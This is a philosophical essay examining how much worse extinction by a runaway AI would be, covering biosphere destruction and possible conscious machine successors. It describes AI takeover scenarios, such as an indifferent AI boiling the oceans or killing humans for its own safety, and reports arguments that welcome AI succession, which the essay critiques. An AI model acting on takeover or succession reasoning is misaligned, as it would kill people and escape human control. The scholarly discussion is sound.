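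If a thousand future people each have a life at +1 or –1, and only well-being counts, survival stops being better than extinction when 500 of the lives are bad. If humanity's own value equals that of 100 good lives, survival stays better until 550 are bad, when total well-being is –100. Fanciullo thinks any such figure is arbitrary, whether it is 60, 100 or 300 lives. A defender of humanity's value could avoid choosing a figure by saying that extinction is better as soon as bad lives outnumber good ones, but then humanity's value amounts to no more than the difference between one barely good life and one barely bad one.

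The defender might say instead that in the middle of the range, survival is neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. We may think the same about the genius of Einstein and Bach. If they were exactly equal, one more paper would have put Einstein ahead, which seems wrong. Fanciullo accepts that this view is coherent, but says that some outcome in the range must still be the first that is worse than extinction, and we have no principled way to tell which.

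Fanciullo does not claim to have refuted the idea that humanity has value of its own, since there could be a fact about how much weight that value has that we cannot discover. Defenders of the idea can add that it is hard to weigh any two kinds of value against each other. Nobody knows exactly how much safety a given amount of privacy is worth, but few people conclude that only one of them matters. It is also hard to say exactly how much pain makes a life not worth living, so the theory that only well-being matters has an unclear boundary too. Fanciullo is right that Frick gives us no way to calculate how much misery survival would be worth. But if future lives would be good on balance, we don't need that calculation, because well-being and humanity's own value both favour survival.

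### Has humanity deserved it?

Mogensen doubts that Cohen's conservatism can do much to support human survival, even in the difficult cases. Suppose our survival would cause so much suffering that the total view favoured extinction, though not by much. The importance of keeping what already exists could tip the balance towards survival, but only if humanity is valuable on the whole, because Cohen wanted to keep only things that are. This is why he saw no reason to conserve an unjust institution with a few good features. Mogensen argues that if human survival would produce that much suffering, this is strong evidence that humanity isn't valuable on the whole, in which case conservatism gives no reason to keep it. He adds that conservatives must also count the species and ecosystems that humans destroy. Greedy neutrality is a further obstacle for those who accept the procreation asymmetry.

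His argument about suffering seems to depend on where the suffering comes from. If people were miserable because they kept tormenting each other, we could reasonably doubt humanity's worth, but if they were miserable because the climate had become harsh, they might deserve only pity. A talented woman with a painful illness does not become less admirable because of the pain, although it may become so bad that letting her die would be kinder.

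Robert Nozick wrote in 1989 that after the Holocaust it "now would not be a special tragedy if humankind ended", because the species that committed it had lost its worthy status. Mogensen finds the remark not altogether clear, but reads Nozick as denying that humanity is still something to preserve in its own right, as one might want to preserve the Grand Canyon or the paintings of Fra Angelico. This view is compatible with mourning every individual death.

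One reply is that the victims were human as well, and so were the people who hid them. If the crimes of some members can take away a whole species' standing, the victims lose theirs too. Frick could also say that he based humanity's value on its capacities, not its record. These include the capacity to respond to moral reasons, which people use when they condemn the Holocaust. Nozick could answer that people used others on Frick's list, such as rational thought and scientific knowledge, to carry it out. Ord holds that past wrongs give us a reason to survive so that we can make amends. Knutzen thinks they give us reasons to remember them and make up for them while we are here, but no reason to keep the species going.

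### Whose reasons are they?

People who want humanity to last may be expressing loyalty to their own kind, which does not show that the world would be worse without us. Cohen distinguished between valuing a thing for its connection to oneself and valuing the particular thing for what it is. A man may treasure his grandfather's cheap watch without expecting strangers to care about it, but he can expect them to care about a Fra Angelico painting. Frick's argument requires humanity to be valuable in the second way, as the painting is.

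Handfield's strongest reason, the last generation's loss of value, is more like the man's reason for keeping the watch. Such reasons are partial, meaning that they depend on our relationship to the people and projects in question. He illustrates this with a simple model in which the well-being of generation *i*, when there are *n* generations in all, is

*w*ᵢ(*n*) = *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ(*n*)

Here *p*ᵢ stands for private goods, which a generation produces and enjoys itself, and *s*ᵢ(*n*) for shared goods, which it gets from later generations carrying on its projects. Suppose the present generation has private goods of 40, and shared goods of 10 if it is the last or 30 if one more generation follows. Having children raises its well-being from 50 to 70. But suppose conditions are about to become so harsh that the children will have private goods of –60 and shared goods of 10. Their well-being will be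 –50, and from an impartial point of view it would be better if they never existed. Their parents would still have a strong reason to create them, and Handfield fears that this might keep them from recognizing the case against it.

He is almost certain that humanity will face this conflict if it lasts long enough, because the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable and, much later, the universe will run out of usable energy. But the conflict arises only if the future is permanently grim. Even several bad centuries do not create it while there is a real chance that later generations will flourish, so the model gives us no reason to welcome extinction by a runaway AI now.

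Handfield also weakens the contrast between partial and impartial reasons by admitting in a note that even a minimally benevolent impartial observer would want our projects to succeed, so their failure counts for something from every point of view. He calls the reasons partial mainly because they will nearly always matter more to the generation whose projects are at stake. Such an observer, though, cares about what the loss means to living people. If humanity also has final value, the observer would have a reason to regret its end even if the last people had no unfinished projects and did not mind being the last.

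## What does the destruction of the rest of life add?

Every loss described so far would occur even if forests grew back over the empty cities, as they might in outcome B. In outcomes C and D the forests die too. How much worse that is depends on what has value besides human beings.

### Why other life might die too

A plague engineered to kill humans would spare most other species, which would then no longer compete with people for land and water. A runaway AI, however, would still need space, materials and power after the last human died. Soares (2023) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no concern for living things would therefore end all sentient life on Earth.

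One of Soares's reasons is that living things store energy, which machines could release by burning them. He recalls, though he has not checked the figure for years, that burning everything alive on a square metre of ground yields about ten times the energy of one day's sunlight there. If so, all life on Earth stores only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight provide, though an indifferent machine might still take it. His more important point is that the AI might surround the Sun with collectors that catch all its light. The Earth would then freeze, whether or not the machines had any use for plants.

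Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a faster end in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In their story, as The Spectator retells it, an AI called Sable darkens the sky with solar cells until crops fail. Its tiny fusion generators copy themselves every hour, and the planet heats up until the oceans boil. Another review, in The Listener, mentions the possibility that a superintelligence turns all organic matter into computing resources. An AI could do these things without malice. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about us, "we tend to die as a side effect". Other species, such as whales and oak trees, would die for the same reason.

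The boiling oceans may sound like science fiction, but the physics behind them is simple. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth loses heat only by radiating it into space. The power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If *x* is the extra heat as a fraction of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, then, very roughly,

new temperature = old temperature × (1 + *x*)^¼

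with both temperatures in kelvin. The average surface temperature is now about 288 kelvin, or 15 °C. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, and humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power. If machines used sixty times as much as we do, their heat would warm the planet by only 0.7 °C. At six thousand times our use, it would equal the absorbed sunlight and bring the average to 69 °C, which would kill nearly all animals and plants. The average would reach 100 °C at about eleven thousand times our use, less than fourteen doublings from today. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the Earth anyway. The danger comes from fusion, or from power brought down from space.

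AI could destroy the rest of life without any single AI planning it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could kill all or almost all humans into five categories, one of which is AI-driven industrial progress that kills people as an unintended side effect. The same industrial progress would presumably kill off many other species.

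Epoch AI's *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates* questions the common claim that swarms of collectors would surround the Sun within a few years of AI automating its own research. But if humans were already dead, a slower machine economy might only delay the destruction of the rest of life.

Other critics accept that an indifferent AI would kill us, but doubt that it would be completely indifferent. Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that sparing the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach in space, so even a very slight wish to keep the Earth as it is might be enough. In a comment on Soares's essay, Paul Christiano similarly argues that humanity would happily spend more than a trillionth of its resources (about $100 a year) on preserving the environment or on many other goals, and he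 sees no good reason to be confident that an AI would lack all such minor concerns.

Soares replies that making an AI care about us even a tiny bit is almost as hard as making it care properly. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 5* likewise calls it unlikely that an AI would care about us even a small amount. Soares also thinks that an AI with a slight interest in us might prefer an improved imitation. Similarly, an AI that liked something like forests might keep something that no forester would recognise as a forest. Sparing the Earth would take little from an AI, so even a weak motive could save it, but an AI with no such motive would have no reason to make even that small sacrifice.

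Greenblatt's argument also suggests a possibility missing from the table of outcomes. Preserving the Earth takes more resources than preserving people, so an AI that cared slightly about humans might boil the oceans and keep the survivors in a shelter. Someone who thinks only humans matter could find this tolerable if the shelter was comfortable, but most people would still consider it an enormous loss.

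The reverse case, outcome B, is possible because humans are dangerous to an AI in a way that other animals are not. Soares points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build a second. But an AI that killed all humans for its own safety and didn't care about other animals would still want their land, so B requires an AI that cares a little about nature, or one that stops growing.

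### What would be lost

On the narrowest account, only sentient animals, those that can feel, lose anything. In the 2024 New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, scientists and philosophers wrote that there is strong evidence of conscious experience in mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. A sentientist, someone who holds this account, values an oak tree for the sake of the jays that nest in it and the people who enjoy its shade.

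A sudden end would deprive each animal of the rest of its life, which might be forty years for an elephant or an afternoon for a mayfly. Most animals alive today would have died within a year anyway. Nearly everything at stake for a sentientist therefore concerns animals not yet born, and the dispute about whether it is a loss if people are never born applies to these animals too.

Paul Taylor defended a much broader account in 1981. He held that every organism has a good of its own, because it grows, maintains itself and reproduces in the way its kind does. Drought is bad for an oak even though the oak feels nothing. In his view, each organism therefore deserves respect for its own sake, and humans have no higher standing than other organisms. On this account, killing plants adds directly to the loss, and so does killing microbes, although some microbes live kilometres underground or in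 water hotter than 100 °C and might outlast the oceans.

Taylor left open whether self-regulating machines could have a good of their own. This makes outcome C awkward for anyone who follows him, because a factory that repairs and copies itself without feeling anything resembles an oak in the respects he thought important. He could say that a living thing's goals are its own, whereas a machine gets its goals from its makers, but a runaway AI pursues goals that nobody chose.

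A third account gives value to wholes, such as species and ecosystems. In *A Sand County Almanac* (1949), the American forester Aldo Leopold proposed that we judge actions by whether they preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the biotic community, meaning the soils, waters, plants and animals of a place. If the last two hundred tigers died on the same day as two hundred house cats, a sentientist might see two losses of similar size. Holmes Rolston, a philosopher who defended duties to species, would see a further loss in the tigers' deaths, because each tiger carries on a form of life that took millions of years to develop, and that form ends when the last tiger dies. He called ending a species in this way "superkilling". A runaway AI that destroyed the biosphere would do this to every species at once.

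J. Baird Callicott, a follower of Leopold, argued in 1980 that the good of the biotic community should determine how much each of its members is worth. The philosopher Tom Regan called such views "environmental fascism" because they seem to permit killing individuals for the good of the whole, and Callicott later softened his position. He also disagreed with Rolston, who thought that species would have value even if no one had ever valued anything. For Callicott, value depends on beings who do the valuing, although what they value need not be useful to them. We can still judge now that a dead Earth would be worse than a living one, but his view gives less support to the idea that it would be a loss even with no one left to value anything.

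### The last man on Earth

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley, who later took the name Sylvan, devised a case to test whether nature matters apart from us. The last man has survived the collapse of the world, and no people will come after him. He sets about destroying every animal and plant he can, and we may suppose that he does so painlessly. Routley thought that this was permissible under traditional Western ethics, which let people do as they wished provided that they did not harm others or do irreparable harm to themselves, and which counted only people as "others". Since most of us think that the last man acts wrongly, Routley concluded that we need a new ethic.

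The last man case works well against the view that only humans matter. It works less well against sentientists, who can say that the last man wrongs the animals, since even a painless death takes away the rest of their lives. Testing their view requires a case without animals. In 1981, Robin Attfield imagined a last man who is the only sentient being left and cuts down the last elm, which could have spread its species again. Many people still feel that he should leave it standing.

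A sentientist can explain that feeling in at least two ways. We learned our attitudes in a world where destroying trees nearly always hurts somebody, and the feeling may persist when we imagine everybody gone. We may also be judging the man. Thomas Hill suggested in 1983 that when someone destroys nature needlessly, we should ask what sort of person would do that. The last man is spiteful, or at best unable to appreciate anything but himself, and we can despise him for that without believing that he owes the elm anything.

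Hill's answer suits a vandal better than a runaway AI, which may have no character to despise. In 1903 the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a test that avoids this problem because it involves no culprit. He asked readers to compare two worlds that nobody will ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth, and to say whether it would be better for the beautiful one to exist. He thought it would. By 1912 he had changed his mind and held that nothing is good in itself unless it contains some feeling. On this later view, a planet of elms and mosses is no better than a planet of bare rock, unless animals might one day live there. Handfield's doubts about saving paintings that no one will see also apply to a meadow with no animals in it, not even bees.

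These cases don't settle whether plants matter for their own sake. The comparison between B and C is easier because the real biosphere contains animals as well as plants. Destroying the biosphere can count as a further loss on all three accounts, although for sentientists it does so only if the animals' lives are good.

### Would nature be better off without us?

Some people concerned about other species think human extinction would be an improvement. Taylor argued that life on Earth would go on without us and would probably do better, and he imagined the living world bidding us good riddance. Callicott suggested that, allowing for differences in size, there should perhaps be about twice as many humans as bears, which would mean a few million people at most. Humans take up a great deal of space, and Mogensen cites estimates that the numbers of land vertebrates fell by 28% on average over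 forty years, and marine vertebrates by 22%.

The philosopher Todd May argued in *The New York Times* in 2018 that human extinction might be both a tragedy and a good thing. It would be a tragedy because no other animal does science or writes plays. But humans destroy habitats and torment animals on farms, and May expected this to continue and probably increase. He asked how much animal suffering and death we would accept to save Shakespeare. His conclusion concerned future people, and he did not think those now alive should die, since they have a lot to lose. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose motto is "May we live long and die out," also rejects killing and asks people to stop having children.

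Taylor's argument favours outcome B only if the machines then leave nature alone. Someone who wants humans gone so that salmon can return to the rivers has no reason to welcome C or D, where there are no salmon and perhaps no rivers. She also has an additional reason to fear a runaway AI, because it might wipe out the salmon in ten years, which humans have not done in ten thousand.

May's point about farms is different, since it concerns animals that benefit by never being bred. According to the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations, people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, around 75 billion of them chickens. Alison Mood and colleagues estimated that fish farms killed between 78 and 171 billion fish in 2019. If humans disappeared, many of the animals in sheds would starve within days, but nobody would breed more. That would happen in B, C and D, so farming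 is no reason to prefer C to B. To prefer C to A because of farming, someone would have to believe that the misery on farms outweighs everything good in human and wild lives, and that people will never give up such farming.

Writers disagree about how miserable these animals are. Most are broiler chickens, which are bred for meat, and the United States alone produces about nine billion of them a year. Many spend most of the day lying in soiled litter because they are too heavy to stand for long, and they develop blisters and sores. The agricultural economists Norwood and Lusk deny that the birds' lives are bad on balance, since they have ample food and water and only about 5% die before slaughter. The birds cannot report how they feel, so this claim can't be checked directly, and other writers consider them the most wretched animals on any farm.

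Mogensen describes a version of the total view on which good human lives could outweigh any number of slightly bad animal lives. It gives each life one score for higher goods, such as autonomy and understanding, and another for ordinary pleasures and pains. We add up each score separately, and the second matters only when the first is tied. Suppose a human life scores (100, 0) and a broiler's life (0, –1). One human and nine billion broilers then total (100, –9 billion), which ranks above an empty world at (0, 0) because 100 is more than 0. This result suits humans, which may be a reason to distrust it. As long as pain counts only towards the second score, the view would also rank a world with one thoughtful person and any number of chickens in agony above an empty one. Mogensen suggests, more modestly, that the best human lives might outweigh lives that fall just short of being worth living,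 but some farmed animals probably have worse lives than that.

### What if wild animals mostly suffer?

A more radical argument is that ending the biosphere could be good for the animals in it. Oscar Horta, a Spanish philosopher, argued in 2010 that most wild animals probably live short lives that contain more suffering than pleasure, because of the way many species reproduce. A female cod can lay millions of eggs in a season, but in a stable population only two of a pair's offspring survive, on average, to breed. If a pair produces a million young that live long enough to feel pain, and each one that fails to survive spends ten seconds dying in pain, the total is about ten million seconds, or nearly four months, of pain.

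Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, extends this worry to insects, which are commonly estimated to outnumber humans by more than a billion to one. If most insects' lives are bad, humans may have done some good even by destroying wild habitats. Callicott himself conjectured in 1980 that animals in farms and laboratories suffer no more than wild animals do from predators, disease, hunger and cold. But because he valued the biotic community as a whole, he did not think this suffering counted against wild nature.

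Heather Browning and Walter Veit, who work on animal welfare and the philosophy of biology, reply that the argument relies too heavily on how animals die. Many young fish and insects may die before they can feel anything, in which case the millions of deaths are little evidence of suffering. Animals that live longer also eat, rest, explore and sometimes play, and evolution may have made these activities enjoyable because they help an animal survive. Browning and Veit think both sides are mostly relying on intuition until researchers can measure welfare in the wild, and they don't claim to have shown that wild lives are good.

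The theoretical case for pessimism has also weakened. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng concluded from a 1995 model that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment in nature. In 2019 he and Zach Groff reported an error in the model, and the corrected version leaves open which predominates. On present evidence it would be rash to welcome the destruction of the biosphere for the animals' sake, and almost as rash to assume that they are glad to be alive. Most of them are tiny creatures, and we know almost nothing about their feelings, if they have any.

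On some theories of population, animals' lives could be good and still count against the biosphere, because a life improves the world only if its well-being is above a critical level. Mogensen points out that a level high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion would probably be above the well-being of most wild animals. The birth of a field mouse with a mildly pleasant life would then make the world worse, and the world would be better without nearly all wild animals. Supporters of these theories could set a lower level for animals with little sense of their own past and future. But if the level for ants is zero, enough barely contented ants would be better than any number of flourishing humans, which is the Repugnant Conclusion again.

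The fate of wild animals also affects the value of outcome B. *Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored* says that discussions of it seldom go beyond the remark that wild animals will go on suffering for millennia. Another intelligent species might also evolve. Humans appeared about 66 million years after the asteroid that killed the large dinosaurs, and the Earth should stay habitable for much longer than that. If large-brained animals survive us, some of what humanity valued, such as science and morality, might exist here again. We have no idea how likely this is, because we know of only one case in which it happened. In C, it could happen only if life started again from nothing.

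### The natural end of life on Earth

The biosphere will eventually die even if nobody destroys it. The Sun grows about 10% brighter every billion years. As the Earth warms, rock weathering will remove more carbon dioxide from the air until plants no longer have enough, and eventually the oceans will evaporate. Estimates of when complex life will end range from less than one billion to nearly two billion years from now. Life has existed for at least three and a half billion years, so most of its natural span has probably passed.

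Humans might be able to extend the biosphere's lifespan. Mogensen reports an argument by Toby Ord that only the technology of our descendants could protect the biosphere from the brightening Sun. A shade in space could block some of the sunlight. In 2001 the astronomers Korycansky, Laughlin and Adams worked out a way to move the Earth into a wider orbit by steering a large asteroid or comet past it about once every six thousand years. Each pass would transfer a little orbital energy to the Earth, and over a billion years or so this could keep pace with the Sun's brightening. They stressed that if the object hit the Earth, it would destroy nearly all of the biosphere.

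Taylor's claim that the living world doesn't need us may therefore be true for several hundred million years and false after that. On his account and Rolston's, this counts in favour of human survival and has to be weighed against the damage that humans do in the meantime. A runaway AI might have the same technical ability, but it would have to want to use it. In outcome A, people may not want to either, and they would have to stop driving species extinct long before the Sun became the main threat. For a sentientist, the extra time is worth having only if the animals alive then have good lives, though people who could move a planet might also know how to improve those lives.

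## Would it matter less if the machines that replaced us were conscious?

In outcomes C and D, humans and the rest of life have died out and machines have covered the Earth. The two could look identical from space, but in D the machines have experiences that matter morally. If those experiences are mostly good, the catastrophe may have destroyed less of value than in C. Some people go further and would welcome a successor, a non-human intelligence that takes humanity's place.

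### What impartiality requires

On the total view, if a machine enjoys an afternoon as much as a human does, the machine's enjoyment adds as much value to the world as the human's.

Many people who worry about extinction already assume that minds on computers matter. Bostrom's largest estimate of future lives, 10⁵⁸, counts digital minds. Someone who cites it to show how much we stand to lose can't consistently ignore the machines in outcome D just because they aren't human.

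Conscious machines might even be better off than we are. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Bostrom describe possible minds they call super-beneficiaries, which would get far more well-being than a human can from the same resources. They might run faster than brains, copy themselves easily and enjoy pleasures that never grow dull. If the energy that keeps one person alive could run a thousand minds, each as happy as that person, a planet of these minds would contain a thousand times as much well-being as a planet of people using the same energy.

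This is a gain only if it is good to create happy beings who would otherwise never exist. People who accept the procreation asymmetry deny that, so they have no reason to welcome happy machines, however many there are.

### The case for stepping aside

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known early case for succession. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that machines would take over human culture and develop it much faster than we can. In *Robot* (1999), he admitted that they could soon displace us from existence, but this did not alarm him much, because he thought of them as our progeny. He wrote that we should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He thought we could probably arrange a comfortable retirement first.

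Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards, took up the idea in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*. He set out his reasoning in four steps on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025:

1. Nobody runs the world, so humanity has no common plan for what should happen.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
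4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AIs or AI-enhanced humans will inevitably succeed us. But if all four steps of his argument are true, they show only that succession will happen, not that it would be good, just as the certainty of death doesn't make death good.

Sutton compares AIs to children to argue that we should welcome being replaced by them. According to a *Wall Street Journal* essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether parents would want a button that turns their child off for doing the wrong thing. When asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

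Good parents let their children go, but they also spend years teaching them how to treat other people, and they don't expect their children to kill them. A runaway AI would pursue goals that nobody chose to give it. It would also kill people of all ages, whereas Moravec imagined humanity retiring. People can object to that killing without believing that DNA is sacred.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, sets a higher standard. By a "worthy successor" he means an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it determine the future of life in our place. Wisdom of Crowds' *Humanity Matters* quotes a passage that calls creating a worthy successor the only ultimate moral aim of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly everything people can). Faggella's main requirements are that the successor be conscious and that it keep extending its own powers.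 He has also said that his project favours slowing AI down, if anything, because a careless race is unlikely to produce a worthy successor. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a guest on Faggella's podcast, offers a different successor in *Joe Carlsmith* (Faggella), a wiser civilisation that uses AI.

The machines in outcome C fail Faggella's test because they feel nothing. Those in D might pass, but if their makers had lost control of them, they would pass only by luck.

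### If a civilisation goes on without us

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, makes a more limited claim. He doesn't want AIs to replace anyone by force, and he calls the death of every human a devastating tragedy, but he denies that it would be *astronomically* bad. If an asteroid killed everyone, no one would be left to build a civilisation among the stars, but AIs that had killed everyone might build one. If that civilisation had value, the catastrophe would still kill eight billion people, but it would not eliminate all the value the future could have held. Barnett concludes that a tiny reduction in this risk would not justify unlimited sacrifices by people now alive, some of whom might be saved by medicines that AI helped develop sooner.

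His argument depends on how much value an AI civilisation would have. He has argued that it need not have less value than ours, even by utilitarian standards. Few humans try to maximise the well-being of all sentient beings. Most of us look after ourselves and our families, and any good we do for the rest of the universe is a by-product. AIs that learned from human writing might have values rather like ours, and they might be conscious too.

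This may underrate the few humans who do try. Suppose a human civilisation uses 99% of its resources for ordinary purposes, and each 1% yields one unit of well-being as a by-product. It uses the last 1% to create flourishing lives deliberately, which yields 400 units, for a total of 499. A machine civilisation that produces well-being only as a by-product gets 100, about a fifth as much. The 400 is purely illustrative, since nobody knows the real ratio, but the example shows why similar everyday motives would not guarantee futures of similar value. Barnett could answer that some machines might be altruists too, which would shrink or close the gap.

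### Would anyone be there to benefit?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the image of a Disneyland without children to describe a society more advanced than any on Earth, full of intricate machinery and economic miracles, in which no one is conscious.

Bostrom also explains how competition could produce an economy without conscious minds. A company today hires outside accountants if they do the books better than its own staff. Digital minds might go much further and hand over parts of their own thinking to specialised programs that plan, calculate or negotiate. Those that did so would outcompete those that kept everything in one mind. If consciousness requires a unified mind, each step would make the economy more productive, but eventually no conscious minds would be left to enjoy what it produced. Bostrom offers this as a possibility. Consciousness might instead prove useful, or come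 with any sufficiently capable mind, and then competition would preserve it.

The philosopher David Chalmers argues that machines can be conscious. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a man's brain cells one by one with chips that do exactly the same job. His behaviour never changes, so he goes on saying that the sunset looks as red as ever. It would be very odd if his experience had faded to nothing, so Chalmers concludes that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, whatever it is made of. This supports the view that a machine organised like a brain would be conscious, but a runaway AI might be organised quite differently.

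Scientific theories of consciousness differ on whether such machines could be conscious. According to global workspace theory, a mind is conscious of information that it makes available to many specialised processes at once, and engineers could build a computer that does this. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware, and an ordinary digital computer has almost none, whatever program it runs. John Searle argued that a computer simulating a mind need not have one, just as a computer simulating a storm need not get wet. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, while 27% rejected or leaned against it.

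Asking the machines whether they were conscious would not settle the question, because an AI that had learned from human writing could describe joy and grief fluently whether or not it felt them.

### Would the machines want anything good?

Suppose the AI is conscious and enjoys making paperclips. Outcome D then contains one contented mind and a vast number of paperclips. That is slightly better than C, but it contains very little of the well-being the future could have held. Most of D's value therefore depends on the AI's goals, because they determine what it creates.

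Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals shaping it were inherited reliably and in detail from human values. He argued this because what we value has many parts and losing one can ruin the rest, not because he thinks only biological humans matter. If you dial nine of the ten digits of a phone number correctly, you don't reach someone who is 90% similar to your friend. An AI with all our values except the dislike of boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. An AI with all our values except concern for conscious experience could go on making discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

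These examples are persuasive for an AI that pushes its goals as far as they will go, but less so for one that does many things in moderation, as people do. Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, also questioned in 2022 whether machines would leave out whole parts of human values. She pointed out that neural networks trained on photographs draw convincing faces without leaving out the nose. But drawing a typical face is easier than finding whatever scores highest as a face, and that search can turn up a strange pattern that no person would recognise. Grace's example shows that machines can learn something complicated, but not whether they would pursue it faithfully once they had great power.

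Paul Christiano treats goals and consciousness separately in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018). He asks when an unaligned AI, one whose goals do not match ours, would be a good successor, meaning that it would be reasonable to hand it the future. An AI could deserve kindness without being a good successor. A cruel emperor is conscious, and it would be wrong to torture him, but that is no reason to give him an empire. Christiano worries that people will sympathise with AIs and go from thinking that they deserve kindness to thinking that they would be good successors.

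Even so, Christiano thinks that some unaligned AIs might be good successors. His most promising candidates are beings that evolve in a simulated world under conditions something like ours, and so might come to care about one another. He also argues from reciprocity that civilisations which could end up at one another's mercy might all do better if each were willing to trust those that would have trusted it. The question matters to him because a good successor would be a fallback if attempts to give AI our own goals failed. His candidates have little in common with an AI that has just killed its makers. Killing them would be some evidence of how the AI would treat other minds, though hardly proof, since the descendants of human conquerors have often lived decently.

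### An illustrative calculation

The doubts about consciousness and about goals can be combined in a simple example, with invented numbers. Let a future in which humans survive have a value of 1. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the machines are conscious, and that if they are, their future is one fifth as good as ours. If they are not, it is worth nothing. The expected value of their future is then

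0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1

or one tenth of ours, before we count the deaths.

On Sagan's figure of 500 trillion future people, the machines' future would be worth as much as 50 trillion human lives. Replacement would therefore mean losing the equivalent of 450 trillion lives, compared with 500 trillion in an extinction that left nothing behind. Barnett would be right that the two outcomes differ, but the loss from replacement would be only a tenth smaller.

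| Chance that the machines are conscious | Value of their future if they are | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | –1 | –0.5 |

Doubling either the chance that the machines are conscious or the value of their future if they are doubles the result, but the value can vary far more. Even if we were certain that the machines were conscious, the result would rise only to 0.2. The value of their future could be almost zero if Yudkowsky is right, well above 1 if they are super-beneficiaries, or negative if they mostly suffer. At a 50% chance of consciousness, their future would have to be twice as good as ours to match it. People who debate succession only in terms of whether machines can feel therefore leave out the larger uncertainty.

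### Is it prejudice to prefer humans?

In 2015, Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for objecting to digital minds taking over. The word usually means ignoring animals' suffering because they are not human, and critics of speciesism compare it to racism.

The charge of prejudice is fair against someone who says that a machine's pain would not matter because a machine feels it, but it does not apply to most objections to succession. If another country planned to kill everyone else on Earth and settle the empty land, on the grounds that its own people were happier, we could doubt that they were happier, distrust their plans for the world and object to the killing, all without prejudice against them. We can object to a runaway AI on the same grounds without being prejudiced against machines.

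If someone would still object to being replaced by machines that were certain to be happy and good, the remaining reason is a preference for our own kind. Bernard Williams defended such a preference in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us, and he thought a human who sided with them would have misunderstood something. In his view, people can be loyal to humanity without believing that humans are objectively more important than everyone else.

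The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* reports that Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, defended "human chauvinism" in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026. He argued that humans built society and civilisation and are therefore entitled to keep directing them, even if AIs join the conversation. The magazine agrees with him about human primacy but complains that he says too little about what makes human life good.

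Racists also appeal to loyalty, so loyalty cannot justify everything. A father may save his own child from a fire before a stranger's, but he may not kill the stranger's child to get his own child a larger house. Similarly, loyalty to humans could justify refusing to hand over the world, but not tormenting conscious machines. Loyalty gives us a reason to prefer A to D, but it doesn't show that A is impartially better.

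If humanity is valuable in the way a particular painting is, Cohen's conservatism might show that replacing it with conscious machines would still be a loss. The machines could reduce that loss, since they might still read Shakespeare or see the paintings in the Uffizi, which nobody could do in C. They might also have the capacities for reason, art and morality on which Frick bases humanity's value. But a runaway AI would have no particular reason to keep the paintings. And even machines devoted to reading Shakespeare would not be the people he wrote about.

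### Would a good successor make up for the killing?

The eight billion people now alive have roughly four billion whole lives' worth of well-being ahead of them, which is one part in 125,000 of Sagan's 500 trillion lives. If the machines' future were even a thousandth of one per cent better than ours, then on the total view it would be better to kill everyone and let the machines take over than to let humanity live.

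Most people would find this monstrous, and many will take it as a reason to reject the total view. But someone can accept the view's ranking of outcomes and still deny that anyone may kill people to bring about the better one, just as the engineer in the earlier example may have no right to kill her colleague. The people who would die have done nothing to forfeit their lives, and someone else's later happiness does not compensate them.

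Outcome A can also contain both humans and happy machines, so we don't have to choose between them. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to super-beneficiaries with giving them 99.99% and leaving humans the rest. For a utilitarian, the second is about 99.99% as good as the first. Humans would still be immensely wealthy with a ten-thousandth of the resources of many galaxies. Outcome A could therefore have nearly everything that could be good about D without anyone being killed.

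A strict utilitarian will point out that the missing share is still large. If the future could hold 10³⁵ lives, a ten-thousandth of it is 10³¹, far more than the number of people alive. But someone who would exterminate humanity to gain that last ten-thousandth must claim that only the total counts, even when it comes to killing. This is a much stronger claim than that machine happiness counts too.

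### The public debate in 2025 and 2026

Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) describes one of Faggella's symposia on worthy successors, held in New York in September 2025. Samuel met people there from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that influence American policy on AI. They disagreed, and some wanted to merge with machines or upload their minds. A researcher at a major AI company told her it was all right if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

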